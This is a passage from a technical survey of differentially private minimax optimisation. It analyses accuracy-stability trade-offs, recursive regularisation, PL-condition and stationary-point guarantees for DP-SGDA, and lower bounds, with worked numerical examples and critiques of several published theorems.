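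The trade-off between stability and accuracy limits this approach, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the loss be xz, with x between −1 and 1 and each record z equal to −1, 0 or 1. If 1/Δ records equal 1 and the rest equal 0, the best output is x = −1. Changing all the ones to −1 moves the best output to x = 1, a distance of 2. But the algorithm's output moves by at most Δ for each changed record, or 1 in total. On at least one of the two datasets, the output is therefore at least 1/2 away from the best output on average. Each unit of distance adds 1/(Δn) to the average loss, so the empirical error on that dataset is at least 1/(2Δn).

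Bassily and colleagues prove their general lower bound with a construction that gives each non-zero record its own coordinate. The one-dimensional version also covers algorithms that are more stable than those in their theorem, with Δ down to about 1/n. The loss is linear and has no maximising variable, so the trade-off remains even for smooth losses and pure minimisation problems.

A proof that adds the empirical error to a generalisation bound must therefore balance 1/(Δn) against that bound. With G = D = 1, the best results are as follows.

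| Generalisation bound | Best Δ | Resulting error | For 50,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ (weak gap) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 0.0045 |
| √Δ (strong gap, smooth losses) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) | 0.027 |
| √n Δ (strong gap, any convex-concave loss) | n^(−3/4) | n^(−1/4) | 0.067 |

This calculation does not involve privacy, and adding noise can only make the errors larger. Reaching n^(−1/2) for the strong gap requires either a generalisation bound proportional to Δ or a different kind of proof.

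### Recursive regularisation

Bassily and colleagues found a different kind of proof, for an algorithm called recursive regularisation. It divides the dataset into parts of n′ = n/log₂ n records, starts from any point (x₀, y₀), and adds 2λ‖x − x₀‖² − 2λ‖y − y₀‖² to the loss. Each round t then does the following:

1. Find an approximate saddle point (xₜ, yₜ) of the current loss on a new part of the data, using a private solver that starts from the previous round's output.
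2. Add 2^(t+1)λ(‖x − xₜ‖² − ‖y − yₜ‖²) to the loss, keeping all the earlier quadratic terms.

The algorithm runs log₂(G/(Dλ)) rounds and outputs the last pair. As with the phases, each round uses a separate part of the data, so the total ε equals that of a single round. The main difference is that the quadratic terms accumulate instead of replacing one another.

The proof follows distances instead of gaps. It shows that the output of round t is within about D/2ᵗ of the saddle point of that round's population problem, by adding three distances:

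- **From the output to the exact saddle point of the round's data.** This contains the solver's error and the privacy noise.
- **From that saddle point to its average over all possible datasets.** The saddle point moves by at most some Δ when one record changes, so it typically lies within √n′ Δ of its average.
- **From this average to the population saddle point.** The average does not depend on the data, so an opponent gains nothing from seeing it, and a bound on the weak gap also bounds its strong gap. Strong curvature then turns the small gap into a small distance.

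At the saddle point of the final population problem, the gradient of the original loss has to balance the gradients of the quadratic terms. The term from round t has a coefficient proportional to 2ᵗλ and a centre at a distance of order D/2ᵗ, so it contributes a gradient of order λD. Adding up the rounds and multiplying by the diameter gives a strong gap of order λD² log n. The smallest λ that the proof allows then leads to

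GD(log^(3/2)(n)/√n + log²(n)√(d log(1/δ))/(nε)).

Apart from logarithms, this is the optimal rate for the strong gap, and it also bounds the excess primal risk.

If the solver starts at an average distance R from the empirical saddle point (x*, y*), its output (x̄, ȳ) must satisfy E[F̂(x̄, y*) − F̂(x*, ȳ)] ≤ Rα for some small α. A bound on the ordinary empirical gap cannot replace this condition, because that gap compares the output with the worst-case x and y, which may be far away even when the starting point is very close to the saddle point. SGDA, extragradient and the proximal-point method all meet the condition. Without privacy, any solver that meets it can be turned into an algorithm with a strong population gap of order α + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, whereas earlier algorithms with the optimal rate relied on using each record only once.

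On smooth losses, the private solver runs an accelerated non-private solver and adds noise to its output. It uses a near-linear number of gradients in n if LD/G stays bounded. On non-smooth losses, the solver is DP-SGDA, stopped when the noise vector becomes about as long as the gradient. It needs at most min(n²ε^(3/2)/√(d log(1/δ)), n^(3/2)) gradients up to constants and logarithms, or about 5 million in the running example. DP-SGDA on its own needs 2.5 billion because it relies on very small steps to stay stable. Recursive regularisation gets its stability from the exact saddle point of the regularised loss, so the solver only has to approximate that point accurately.

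The guarantee is only useful for very large datasets. For 50,000 records, the logarithmic factors alone multiply the sampling term by 36 and the privacy term by 117. The theorem for smooth losses also sets λ to at least 48G/(D√n′), plus a similar privacy term. For this dataset, λ is so large that the formula for the number of rounds gives a negative value. With the constants in the proof, 10,000 dimensions and the same ε and δ, the bound on the strong gap falls below the trivial value of GD at about half a billion records. A tighter analysis might reduce this number considerably.

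### Comparison

In the table, "optimal" means 1/√n + √d/(nε). The rates omit G, D and logarithms. The gradient counts omit logarithms except where they distinguish two methods. For DP-SGDA on non-smooth losses, Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues also count n² gradients.

| Algorithm | Source | Loss | Error measure | Rate | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGDA | Yang and colleagues | Convex-concave, smooth | Weak gap | Optimal | n^(3/2) |
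| DP-SGDA | Yang and colleagues | Convex-concave | Weak gap | Optimal | n² |
| Noisy extragradient, single pass | Boob and Guzmán | Convex-concave, smooth | Strong gap | d^(1/4)/√(nε) | n |
| Noisy extragradient, multi-pass | Boob and Guzmán | Convex-concave, smooth | Weak gap | Optimal | n² |
| Noisy proximal point, single pass | Boob and Guzmán | Convex-concave, smooth | Strong gap | n^(−1/3) + √d/(n^(2/3)ε) | n log n |
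| Noisy proximal point, multi-pass | Boob and Guzmán | Convex-concave, smooth | Weak gap | Optimal | n^(3/2) log n |
| Noise added to a solver's output | Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues | Strongly convex-strongly concave, smooth | Strong gap | κ²(1/(μn) + d/(μn²ε²)) | n + κ√n |
| The same in phases | Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues | Convex-concave, smooth | Weak gap | Optimal up to logarithms | n |
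| Recursive regularisation | Bassily and colleagues | Convex-concave, smooth | Strong gap | Optimal up to logarithms | n |
| Recursive regularisation | Bassily and colleagues | Convex-concave | Strong gap | Optimal up to logarithms | min(n²ε^(3/2)/√d, n^(3/2)) |

Near-linear algorithms for smooth minimax problems can also speed up some non-smooth minimisation problems. For example, the maximum of k smooth convex losses has kinks where one loss overtakes another, but its minimax form, used in distributionally robust optimisation, is smooth. Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues point out that a private minimax algorithm can then replace the slower private methods for general non-smooth losses. The fastest general method they list needs about min(n^(5/4)d^(1/8), n^(3/2)/d^(1/8)) gradients, or 2.4 million in the running example. This replacement requires a bound on the value function Φ, which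 recursive regularisation provides through the strong gap but a weak-gap guarantee does not.

When the k losses are the average losses of k groups of people, each record in Boob and Guzmán's formulation is a bundle of one sample from each group, so n counts bundles rather than people. With 50,000 people in ten equal groups, there are 5,000 bundles, which makes the sampling term 3.2 times as large as for 50,000 separate records and the privacy term ten times as large. The maximum length of the gradient in y also grows in proportion to √k, because that gradient is the list of the k losses.

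## Why the convex-concave proof does not extend to non-convex losses

All the accuracy guarantees so far require a loss that is convex in x and concave in y. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in x, and the proof for DP-SGDA then fails in three places, even if the loss is strongly concave in y.

### A saddle point may not exist

Let x and y lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be 2xy − y² − x²/2, which is minimised over x and maximised over y. The loss is strongly concave in y, but it is also concave in x. The best response to x is y = x, so the value function is Φ(x) = x²/2, which is smallest at x = 0. The best response there is y = 0, but with y fixed at 0 the loss is −x²/2, and moving x to 1 or −1 lowers it, so there is no saddle point.

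The gap that the averaging proof bounds is at least 1/2 for every pair in this example, even when x is exactly at the minimum of Φ. The weak gap is also a poor guide, because it is zero when y = 0 and x is chosen by a coin flip between its two worst values, 1 and −1. Φ still has a minimum, so guarantees for non-convex losses use the excess primal risk or the size of Φ's gradient.

### The average can be worse than the iterates

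As the two-weight network showed, a low average loss over the run does not guarantee a low loss at the average point unless the loss is convex.

The averaging proof also needs convexity to bound the excess loss using gradients. This bound fails for the non-convex loss (x² − 1)², which has zero gradient at x = 0 even though its value there is 1 and its minimum is 0.

The algorithm therefore has to release a single iterate, and Yang and colleagues analyse the last one. On the loss xy, the last iterate of SGDA does not converge, so their proof needs another property of the loss to make the iterates converge.

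### Two runs can move apart exponentially

In the stability argument, a step on shared records multiplies the squared distance between the two runs by at most 1 + L²η² if the loss is smooth and convex-concave. Without convexity, it can multiply the distance itself by as much as 1 + ηL. This happens with the loss −Lx²/2, because a descent step takes x to (1 + ηL)x and so multiplies the distance between two runs by the same factor.

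With ηL = 0.01, a thousand steps increase the distance by at most about 5% on a convex-concave loss, but can increase it by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, on a non-convex loss.

Taking smaller steps does not reduce the growth if the total step size ηT stays the same, because the growth factor is about exp(LηT). In contrast, the convex-concave factor exp(L²η²T/2) approaches 1 as the steps get smaller. The convex-concave guarantee uses a total step size of up to √n. For 60,000 records, with D, G and L set to 1, this is about 245, which gives a non-convex growth factor of about exp(245), or 10¹⁰⁶.

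The growth is slower if the steps shrink like c/t, because they then sum to only about c log T. Lei and colleagues prove that alternating SGDA with such steps has a weak generalisation error of order T^(cL/(cL+1))/n on smooth losses, convex or not. With T = n = 60,000, this rate is 0.004 for cL = 1 but 0.37 for cL = 10.

With c = 1/L, 60,000 of these steps add up to only about 12 steps of length 1/L, and doubling that total would take more than 6 billion steps. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, point out that such a schedule may need exponentially many steps to reach even an approximate stationary point. Lei and colleagues allow larger steps if the downward curvature shrinks during the run. If it shrinks like 1/√t, steps that shrink at nearly the same rate give the same order of generalisation error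 as in the convex-concave case.

Charles and Papailiopoulos also construct an example in which replacing one record can change where full-batch gradient descent ends, however large the dataset is. Their model has a single weight w and predicts w²u² + wu from a feature u. On their data, the average squared error has two local minima, separated by a local maximum near w = 0.6. Replacing one record slightly changes the slope near this maximum, so two runs of full-batch gradient descent from the same point there can move in opposite directions and reach different minima. Their losses on some record then differ by at least 1/2. Stochastic gradient descent with an initial step size of 1 is stable on this example because its first step usually uses a record that both datasets share, which moves both runs away from the maximum in the same direction.

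### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Yang and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition in x. A function h satisfies it with constant ν > 0 if, for every x,

½‖∇h(x)‖² ≥ ν(h(x) − min h).

A point with zero gradient must therefore be a global minimum, but h need not be convex and can have many minima. For example, x² + 3 sin²x satisfies the condition with ν = 0.175 but is not convex, since its second derivative is −4 at x = π/2. Its slope falls to 1.55 around x = 2.2, where the function is still 6.8 above its minimum, but reaches zero only at x = 0.

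On an L-smooth function with this property, a gradient descent step of size η ≤ 1/L multiplies the gap between the function's value and its minimum by at most 1 − ην. Gradient descent therefore converges to a global minimum at a geometric rate, as it does under strong convexity.

In the minimax problem, Yang and colleagues assume that the empirical loss F̂ satisfies the PL condition in x for every fixed y, and that every record's loss is strongly concave in y with constant μ. The empirical value function Φ̂ then satisfies the condition with the same ν. Its gradient at x is the gradient of F̂ in x at the best response ŷ(x), so

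½‖∇Φ̂(x)‖² ≥ ν(F̂(x, ŷ(x)) − min over x′ of F̂(x′, ŷ(x))) ≥ ν(Φ̂(x) − min Φ̂).

The second inequality holds because F̂(x′, ŷ(x)) is never larger than Φ̂(x′).

They also assume that the empirical problem has a saddle point, but this already follows from the PL condition if Φ̂ has a minimum x* in the interior of the domain. The gradient of Φ̂ is zero at x*, so by the PL condition x* minimises F̂ with y fixed at ŷ(x*), and (x*, ŷ(x*)) is a saddle point. The example without a saddle point violates the PL condition, since −x²/2 has zero gradient at its maximum.

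### Deriving the rate

The first part of the proof bounds the optimisation error r, which is the average of Φ̂(x_T) − min Φ̂. The maximising variable has to follow a moving target, because ŷ(x) changes with every update of x. Noise leaves a squared error in y proportional to η_y, and the target's movement adds one proportional to (η_x/η_y)². With η_x of order 1/t, these two errors balance when η_y is of order t^(−2/3), and both are then of that order too. An error in y makes the gradient for x inaccurate, so Φ̂ converges no faster:

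r = O((κ^3.5/ν^2.5) · (1/m + dσ²)/T^(2/3)).

Here m is the batch size and σ is the privacy noise. The second part bounds the generalisation error without following the two runs step by step, which avoids the exponential growth:

1. Under the PL condition, the loss rises by at least ν/2 times the squared distance to the nearest minimum. Each run therefore ends within about √(2r/ν) of a minimum of its own empirical problem.
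2. If the minima for the two datasets correspond, they are at a distance of order 1/n from each other.
3. Strong concavity in y turns the distance between the outputs into a generalisation error at most G(1 + κ) times as large.

The generalisation error is therefore of order κ(√(r/ν) + 1/n). Comparing the result with the population minimum adds at most 4G²/(μn), because the loss is strongly concave in y.

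The privacy theorem sets σ² to a multiple of T log(1/δ)/(nε)². With T of order n, r is of order 1/(m n^(2/3)) + d log(1/δ)/(n^(5/3)ε²). Its square root is the largest term in the total, and treating m as a constant gives an excess primal risk on the population of

O((κ^2.75/ν^1.75) · (n^(−1/3) + √(d log(1/δ))/(n^(5/6)ε))).

For non-convex losses, the privacy noise does not cancel from the generalisation error as it does in the convex-concave proof, because the noise limits how close each run gets to a minimum. The square root then makes the effect of the noise much larger.

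### Comparison with the convex-concave rate

The following table omits constants and assumes 60,000 records, 10,000 dimensions, ε = 1 and δ = 1/n².

| Guarantee for DP-SGDA | Error measure | Sampling term | Privacy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave | Weak gap | 0.0041 | 0.0078 | 0.012 |
| PL-strongly-concave, as stated | Excess primal risk | 0.0255 | 0.0489 | 0.074 |
| PL-strongly-concave, batches of 122 | Excess primal risk | 0.0023 | 0.0489 | 0.051 |

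Both terms of the stated rate are larger than in the convex-concave case by a factor of n^(1/6), or 6.3. Reducing the sampling term from 0.0255 to 0.0041 would take about 15 million records.

The last row corrects an inconsistency in the batch size. The rate treats it as a constant, but with T = n the privacy theorem requires batches of order √(nε), which the explicit formula puts at 122 records. Larger batches reduce the sampling term to order n^(−7/12) for fixed ε, so nearly all of the remaining bound comes from privacy.

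The constants matter more than the powers of n. With κ = 10 and ν = 0.1, the factor κ^2.75/ν^1.75 is about 32,000, which makes the bound useless for 60,000 records. The proof also requires a step size in y of at most 1/L. With L = 1 and the same κ and ν, its step-size formula exceeds that limit for the first 69 million steps, so the proof does not cover a run of 60,000 steps.

The slow rate may come from the method of proof. Without privacy, Lei and colleagues obtain an excess primal risk between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1) for alternating SGDA, assuming the PL condition in x and strong concavity in y. They use step sizes of order 1/t and stop after somewhat more than √n steps, before the two runs being compared have moved far apart. If both runs shared the same privacy noise, it would cancel in the comparison, so a similar argument might also improve the private rate.

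### Whether the nearest saddle points correspond

The second step of the generalisation argument depends on Yang and colleagues' Assumption 4. Let p be the saddle point for S nearest to the output of the run on S. The assumption is that, among the saddle points for the neighbouring dataset S′, the one nearest to p is also the one nearest to the output of the run on S′.

This holds automatically if each dataset has only one saddle point. Charles and Papailiopoulos, who introduced the assumption for ordinary minimisation, call it "extremely strict" and say it generally fails when there are infinitely many minima. In the two-weight network, the minima form a curve, such as θ₁θ₂ = 1 for one dataset and θ₁θ₂ = 1.001 for its neighbour. The loss does not determine where on the curve a run ends, so two runs that drift slightly differently will not end at exactly corresponding points.

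An approximate match would be enough, because any mismatch adds to the distance between the outputs. Yang and colleagues suggest that privacy should make the mismatch small, since the outputs on neighbouring datasets have similar distributions, but they leave this unproven.

The definition of privacy alone is too weak to prove this. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, changing one record can move up to 46% of the output's probability to a different part of the domain. The average mismatch could then be almost half the domain's diameter, however large n is. A proof would have to use the steps of DP-SGDA, and would again face the problem of runs moving apart.

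Lei and colleagues avoid the assumption by instead bounding the difference between population and empirical loss at the output pair. Under the PL condition in both variables, this difference is of order 1/n plus the output's distance from the nearest stationary point. However, this bound fixes y at the algorithm's output, whereas the excess primal risk takes the maximum over y for each x.

### Whether neural networks satisfy the condition

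Yang and colleagues justify the PL condition for AUC maximisation by citing Liu and colleagues and, like them, using leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Yang and colleagues use a network with 256 hidden units in their experiments, but the proof by Liu and colleagues covers only a single unit, on the population loss, when the features of both classes average to zero. The proof establishes the condition for the average pair loss, and therefore for Φ, but not for F̂ at every fixed y.

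A network with two layers of weights cannot satisfy the condition everywhere, however many hidden units it has. If all the weights and biases are zero, every record gets the same score. Small changes to the weights alter the differences between scores only through products of two small numbers, so the gradient is zero at this point. But the loss is not at its minimum there if other weights separate the classes better.

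The condition can still hold in part of the space. For the two-weight loss (θ₁θ₂ − 1)², half the squared gradient norm is 2(θ₁² + θ₂²) times the loss, so the condition holds with ν = 2R² outside a circle of radius R around the origin. Charles and Papailiopoulos prove a similar result for deep linear networks. If no layer shrinks any vector to less than τ times its length, then ν is proportional to ℓτ^(2ℓ−2), where ℓ is the number of layers. With τ = 0.5, ℓτ^(2ℓ−2) is 0.5 for two layers but only about 0.00004 for ten.

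They also prove that the condition holds almost everywhere for a single layer of leaky ReLU units with squared error and a full-rank data matrix, provided there are at least as many features as records. With fewer features, the loss can have more than one local minimum. For example, take one unit with a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs and two records, one with feature 1 and target 1, the other with feature −1 and target 0.9. The total squared error has local minima of 0.99 and 1.18, so a run can stop at the higher one.

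The best case for the condition comes from very wide networks. Liu and colleagues cite results that a sufficiently wide network has a global minimum close to its random starting weights, and that the condition holds in the region around those weights. A run that stays in this region needs the condition only there. But a wider network has more weights and so a longer noise vector, which could push a private run out of the region.

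Unbalanced data can also make the PL constant very small. Liu and colleagues pass from the pair loss to Φ using a lemma in which the guaranteed constant depends on the share p of positive records. With p = 0.01 and the other constants equal to 1, the lemma guarantees a PL constant of only 0.00005. Using that value makes the bound of Yang and colleagues more than 30 million times larger.

Zhang and colleagues note that finding the global minimum of a non-convex Φ is NP-hard in general, so the PL condition has to exclude the hard cases. They drop the condition and instead look for a point where the gradient of Φ is small, which need not be a global minimum.

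## Convergence to stationary points when the maximising side is strongly concave

Finding the global minimum of Φ is NP-hard in general, so guarantees without the PL condition are for stationary points. A point x is α-stationary if ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ α. Lin, Jin and Jordan use the same target for non-private training in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019). They point out that in adversarial training people want the robust classifier x, not the perturbations y, which is a reason to judge the output by Φ alone.

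A small gradient is a much weaker guarantee than a small excess risk. For example, the two-layer AUC network with all its weights at zero is a stationary point but ranks records no better than chance. An algorithm that ignored the data and released this network would be perfectly private and have no error as measured by the gradient. Also, since the norm of ∇Φ never exceeds G_x, the limit on each record's gradient in x, any bound above G_x is trivial.

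Unless stated otherwise, Φ is the value function of the empirical loss in what follows.

### A slow x and a fast y

With equal step sizes, gradient descent-ascent can diverge even when Φ is a parabola. For the loss xy − x²/2 − y²/4, the best response to x is y = 2x, and Φ(x) = x²/2. With both step sizes at 0.1, the iterates spiral outwards, growing by about 2.7% per step. If only the step size for x is reduced, to 0.025, they spiral inwards, shrinking by about 1.2% per step.

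For a fixed y, this loss is concave in x, so descent moves x away from the minimum of Φ. Only y's response to x brings x back, and y has to respond quickly enough. With small steps, the method converges on this loss if η_x is slightly less than half of η_y.

Earlier algorithms with guarantees for such problems mostly used nested loops, solving the maximisation almost exactly before each step in x. Lin and colleagues showed that a single loop is enough if η_y is of order 1/L and η_x is of order 1/(κ²L). With a single loop, yₜ may be far from the best response ŷ(xₜ), and the gradient in x at (xₜ, yₜ) may then not be a descent direction for Φ. They handle this by treating the maximisation as a concave problem whose objective changes slowly. Since ŷ moves at most κ times as far as x, yₜ can get close to ŷ(xₜ) if x moves slowly enough.

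### Tracking both errors

Let eₜ be the average squared distance between yₜ and ŷ(xₜ). The proof bounds eₜ and the decrease of Φ together. The constants come from Zhang and colleagues, who use η_y = 1/L and η_x = 1/(16(κ+1)²L).

1. An ascent step in y multiplies the squared distance to the current best response by at most 1 − 1/κ, apart from noise.
2. The step in x then moves the best response by up to κ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖. Combining the two distances weakens the contraction to 1 − 1/(2κ) and adds at most 2κ³‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖².
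3. The length of the step in x is η_x times the gradient used, which differs from ∇Φ(xₜ) by at most L times the error in y. This gives eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(4κ)) eₜ + 4κ³η_x² E‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² + noise.
4. Because Φ is smooth, each step in x lowers it on average by at least (7/16) η_x‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖², minus (9/16) η_xL²eₜ and a noise term.

Step 3 implies that an error in y fades over about 4κ steps. Summing this error over the run and substituting into step 4 shows that the movement of the best response adds at most (9/256) η_x times the sum of the squared gradients to the bound on Φ. The decrease in Φ is (112/256) η_x times the same sum, which is larger. The added term is proportional to κ⁴L²η_x³, which explains why η_x must be of order 1/(κ²L). In the parabola example, this choice makes η_x about 333 times smaller than η_y, although a factor slightly above two is enough.

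Φ cannot fall by more than Δ = Φ(x₀) − min Φ, so the gradients cannot stay large for long. Up to constants, the average of E‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² over the run is at most

(κ²LΔ + κL²D²)/T + κB²/m + d_xσ_x² + κd_yσ_y².

Here D is the diameter of the feasible set for y, B² is the variance of the records' gradients, and d_x and d_y are the dimensions of x and y. Releasing one iterate at random turns this average into a guarantee for the output, but the proof does not cover the last iterate.

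Without privacy noise, reaching a gradient norm of α takes about κ²/α² steps, and the same number of gradient evaluations if gradients are exact. With random batches, the batch size m must be about κ/α², which brings the total to about κ³/α⁴ evaluations. Both counts match those of Lin and colleagues.

### The effect of privacy noise

The privacy theorem sets the variances σ_x² and σ_y² to a multiple of T log(1/δ)/(nε)². Leaving out logarithms and all constants, the bound on the squared gradient norm becomes

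1/T + dT/(nε)².

Extra steps reduce the first term but force the algorithm to add more noise at every step. The sum is smallest at T = nε/√d, where both terms are √d/(nε). The expected norm is at most the square root of the expected square, so the gradient norm is of order

d^(1/4)/√(nε).

With 60,000 records, 100,000 dimensions and ε = 1, the best run has only about 190 steps. Both terms are then 0.0053, and the gradient norm is of order 0.073. A run of 2,000 steps would reduce the first term to 0.0005 but raise the second to 0.056. Halving the gradient norm takes four times as many records.

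Noise in y carries an extra factor of κ because errors in y persist for about 4κ steps. This also indicates how to divide the privacy budget between the two variables. Minimising d_xσ_x² + κd_yσ_y² for a fixed total privacy cost gives y a share of

G_y√(κd_y) / (G_x√d_x + G_y√(κd_y)).

In AUC maximisation, y is a single number. With the earlier gradient limits of 30 and 1.5, 100,000 weights and κ = 100, its share of the budget is about 0.2%. Using the same noise level for both variables gives almost exactly this split, so it gives a better value of this bound than giving each variable half the budget.

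### Whether the stated batch size is private

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues sets both the number of steps and the batch size to order nε/√(d log(1/δ)). Their privacy theorem requires ε to be below a constant times m²T/n². Substituting the two choices, without logarithms, turns this condition into

n > d^(3/2)/ε², up to a constant.

The explicit batch formula m = n√(ε/(4T)) sets the constant to 1/4. With 100,000 dimensions and ε = 1, the condition then requires about 8 million records. With 60,000 records, batches of 190 and 190 steps, the privacy theorem applies only for ε up to about 0.008, so the accuracy and privacy theorems do not apply together at this size.

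Larger batches fix the problem, because the noise formula does not depend on m and the accuracy bound improves as m grows. The explicit formula gives 2,178 records per batch, or about 410,000 evaluations of each gradient over the run. Using the full dataset at every step avoids the condition on m and removes the sampling error, but it takes 11.4 million evaluations. Both options keep the rate of d^(1/4)/√(nε).

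### An earlier proof, for fair classifiers

Zhang and colleagues present their rate as an improvement on a 2022 result for reinforcement learning, which they call the only earlier work on the general nonconvex-strongly-concave case. But Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta had already proved the same rate for the same algorithm in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022). Their theorem bounds the squared gradient norm of the empirical Φ by order √(d log(1/δ))/(nε), and taking the square root gives Zhang and colleagues' bound.

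In two respects the earlier theorem is more informative. It states the condition on the batch size as T ≥ n²ε/(4m²), which is the explicit formula above rearranged. It also keeps the two variables separate. With a single smoothness constant L, the bound on the squared norm is of order

√(κ²LΔ + κL²D²) · (G_x√d_x + √κ G_y√d_y) · √log(1/δ)/(nε).

The squared gradient norm can grow like κ^(3/2) when y has many dimensions, but the growth is closer to κ when y has only a few. For κ = 100, these rates multiply the gradient norm by about 32 and 10, respectively.

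The theorem's noise level is too low by a factor of about √2. It is enough to protect the gradients in x alone or those in y alone, but the algorithm uses both. Correcting the noise level does not change the rate.

The application in Lowy and colleagues is a classifier whose predictions should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as race. They add a penalty for dependence to the training loss. With q(j, r) for the share of people who have attribute r and receive prediction j, the penalty is

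Σ q(j, r)²/(q(j) q(r)) − 1,

which is zero exactly when predictions and attributes are independent. As with the AUC loss, the squares of averages prevent the penalty from splitting into one term per record, and a maximising variable removes them:

q(j, r)²/(q(j) q(r)) = max over w of 2w q(j, r)/√q(r) − w² q(j).

Each pair of prediction and attribute values has its own w, so y has four coordinates when both are binary. The penalty is strongly concave in w, with a constant proportional to the smallest q(j). If the classifier almost stops predicting one class, that constant approaches zero and κ becomes very large, although κ is fixed in the theorem.

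The algorithm computes the attribute shares q(r) exactly from the confidential data, but the sensitivity calculation includes only the term for the person whose record changes. The share of positive records in AUC maximisation causes the same difficulty.

### Temporal-difference learning

The reinforcement-learning result comes from *Differentially Private Temporal Difference Learning with Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Optimization* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2022). It appeared in January 2022, nine months before the paper on fair classifiers, although the later paper describes its guarantee as the first for private nonconvex minimax problems.

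Temporal-difference learning trains a network to predict the total future reward from each state. It compares the prediction for one state with the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. If b is the average of this discrepancy times the network's gradient, and A is the average outer product of that gradient with itself, the training loss is

½ bᵀA⁻¹b = max over y of b·y − ½ yᵀAy.

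The right-hand side is an average over single transitions from one state to the next, so stochastic gradients can be used. The vector y has as many coordinates as the network has weights. Strong concavity requires A to be positive definite, and when A is an average over n recorded transitions, this is possible only if n is at least the number of weights. The condition therefore fails for a network with 100,000 weights and 60,000 recorded transitions.

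The algorithm differs from DP-SGDA in using momentum, which means that each update follows a running average of noisy gradients. Its step sizes for x and y are of the same order. Zhao and colleagues measure its error by the sum of three quantities:

- the length of the step in x divided by its step size
- the distance between the running average and the true gradient in x
- L times the distance from y to its best response.

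They prove that this sum, for the population loss, is of order d^(1/8)/(nε)^(1/4) up to logarithms.

Zhang and colleagues object that the sum does not directly measure how close a model is to a stationary point. But if x is unconstrained, the first quantity is the length of the running average, so the sum is at least ‖∇Φ(x)‖ by the triangle inequality. The result therefore bounds the gradient norm, though at a slower rate.

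The slower rate comes from the small number of records the algorithm uses. It takes about nε/√d steps and uses one transition per step, so in the running example it uses about 190 of the 60,000 records. Even without privacy, N stochastic gradients give a gradient norm of order N^(−1/4), which is 0.27 for N = 190. DP-SGDA takes the same number of steps, but its larger batches average away most of the sampling error.

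Such a short run also conflicts with the paper's privacy theorem, which requires a noise variance of at least 2.8G² per coordinate. For 60,000 records, 100,000 dimensions, ε = 1 and δ = 1/n², the accuracy theorem gives about 40 steps once the logarithm is included. The noise formula, with its free parameter set to minimise the noise, then gives a variance of about 0.00001G², which is too small to hide the gradient of a single transition. Any given transition has about a 0.07% chance of being in the run, far above δ, so the stated accuracy and privacy do not both hold. The October 2022 theorem has a batch-size condition that an implementation can meet, which makes it the better candidate for the first complete guarantee, apart from the correction to its noise.

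These bounds are for algorithms that protect one transition at a time, but a patient's treatment history contains many. Zhao and colleagues also give a version that protects whole trajectories by adding noise proportional to the trajectory's length. For 600 patients with 100 transitions each, the bound for this version is ten times as large as the bound for 60,000 separate transitions.

### Lower bounds

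Zhang and colleagues prove that for some losses every private algorithm has a gradient norm of at least order √(d log(1/δ))/(nε), capped at a constant. They start from a known lower bound for private minimisation of a loss g(x; z) and define

f(x, y; z) = g(x; z) − ½‖y‖², with y in the unit ball.

The best response is always y = 0, so Φ is the average of g, and a private algorithm for the minimax problem would also solve the minimisation problem. The d in this argument is the dimension of x, so extra dimensions in y do not strengthen the bound.

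As in the convex-concave case, the added error comes from estimating an average privately. If g = ½‖x‖² − x·z, the gradient of the average loss is x minus the average record, so any x with a small gradient is a good estimate of that average.

The loss used to prove the lower bound is convex, so the bound reflects the effect of privacy alone. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the upper bound for DP-SGDA is the square root of the lower bound. In the running example, reducing the upper bound to the level of the lower one would take about 11 million records.

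For worst-group problems, the same paper claims a larger lower bound of order d√d/(nε). The loss is the weighted sum of k group losses minus ½‖y‖², where y is the list of weights. For k groups of n/k records, the claimed bound is

k√(d_x)/(nε),

and d√d/(nε) is the case where k and d_x both equal d.

The published proof does not establish the factor k. It gives every group an identical copy of a hard dataset with n/k records, so that all the group losses are equal, then applies the earlier bound with n/k in place of n. But changing one record of the hard dataset changes k records of the full one, and an algorithm with privacy parameter ε for one record has a parameter of about kε for k records. Replacing n by n/k and ε by kε leaves nε unchanged, so the factor k disappears.

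A different construction restores it by putting the hard dataset in only one group and giving every other group a constant loss at least 1 below the hard group's, which is possible if the hard loss is bounded below. The best response then puts all its weight on the hard group, and Φ is that group's loss minus ½. Each record of the hard dataset now appears only once in the full dataset, so the earlier bound applies with n/k records and the original ε.

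The factor k arises because, when all the weight is on one group, each record in that group has an influence of k/n on the gradient instead of 1/n. Hiding that influence takes k times as much noise.

### The size of the gap

The following values are for 60,000 records, 100,000 dimensions and ε = 1, with constants and logarithms left out. The last row uses ten groups and the repaired construction.

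| Result | Source | Quantity bounded | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, momentum method | Zhao and colleagues | Three-part sum, population loss | d^(1/8)/(nε)^(1/4) | 0.27 |
| Upper bound, DP-SGDA | Lowy and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Gradient norm of Φ, empirical loss | d^(1/4)/√(nε) | 0.073 |
| Lower bound, general | Zhang and colleagues | Gradient norm of Φ, empirical loss | √d/(nε) | 0.0053 |
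| Lower bound, worst group | Zhang and colleagues, repaired | Gradient norm of Φ, empirical loss | k√d/(nε) | 0.053 |

The values compare orders of growth and do not estimate the error of a real model. With κ = 10, δ = 1/n², full batches, and L, G, Δ and D all set to 1, the explicit inequality of Zhang and colleagues gives a bound of about 51 on the squared gradient norm at the best number of steps, although the squared norm cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 3.6 million records. The inequality omits the constant in the noise formula, and setting that constant to 8, as in the explicit version, raises the requirement to about 30 million records.

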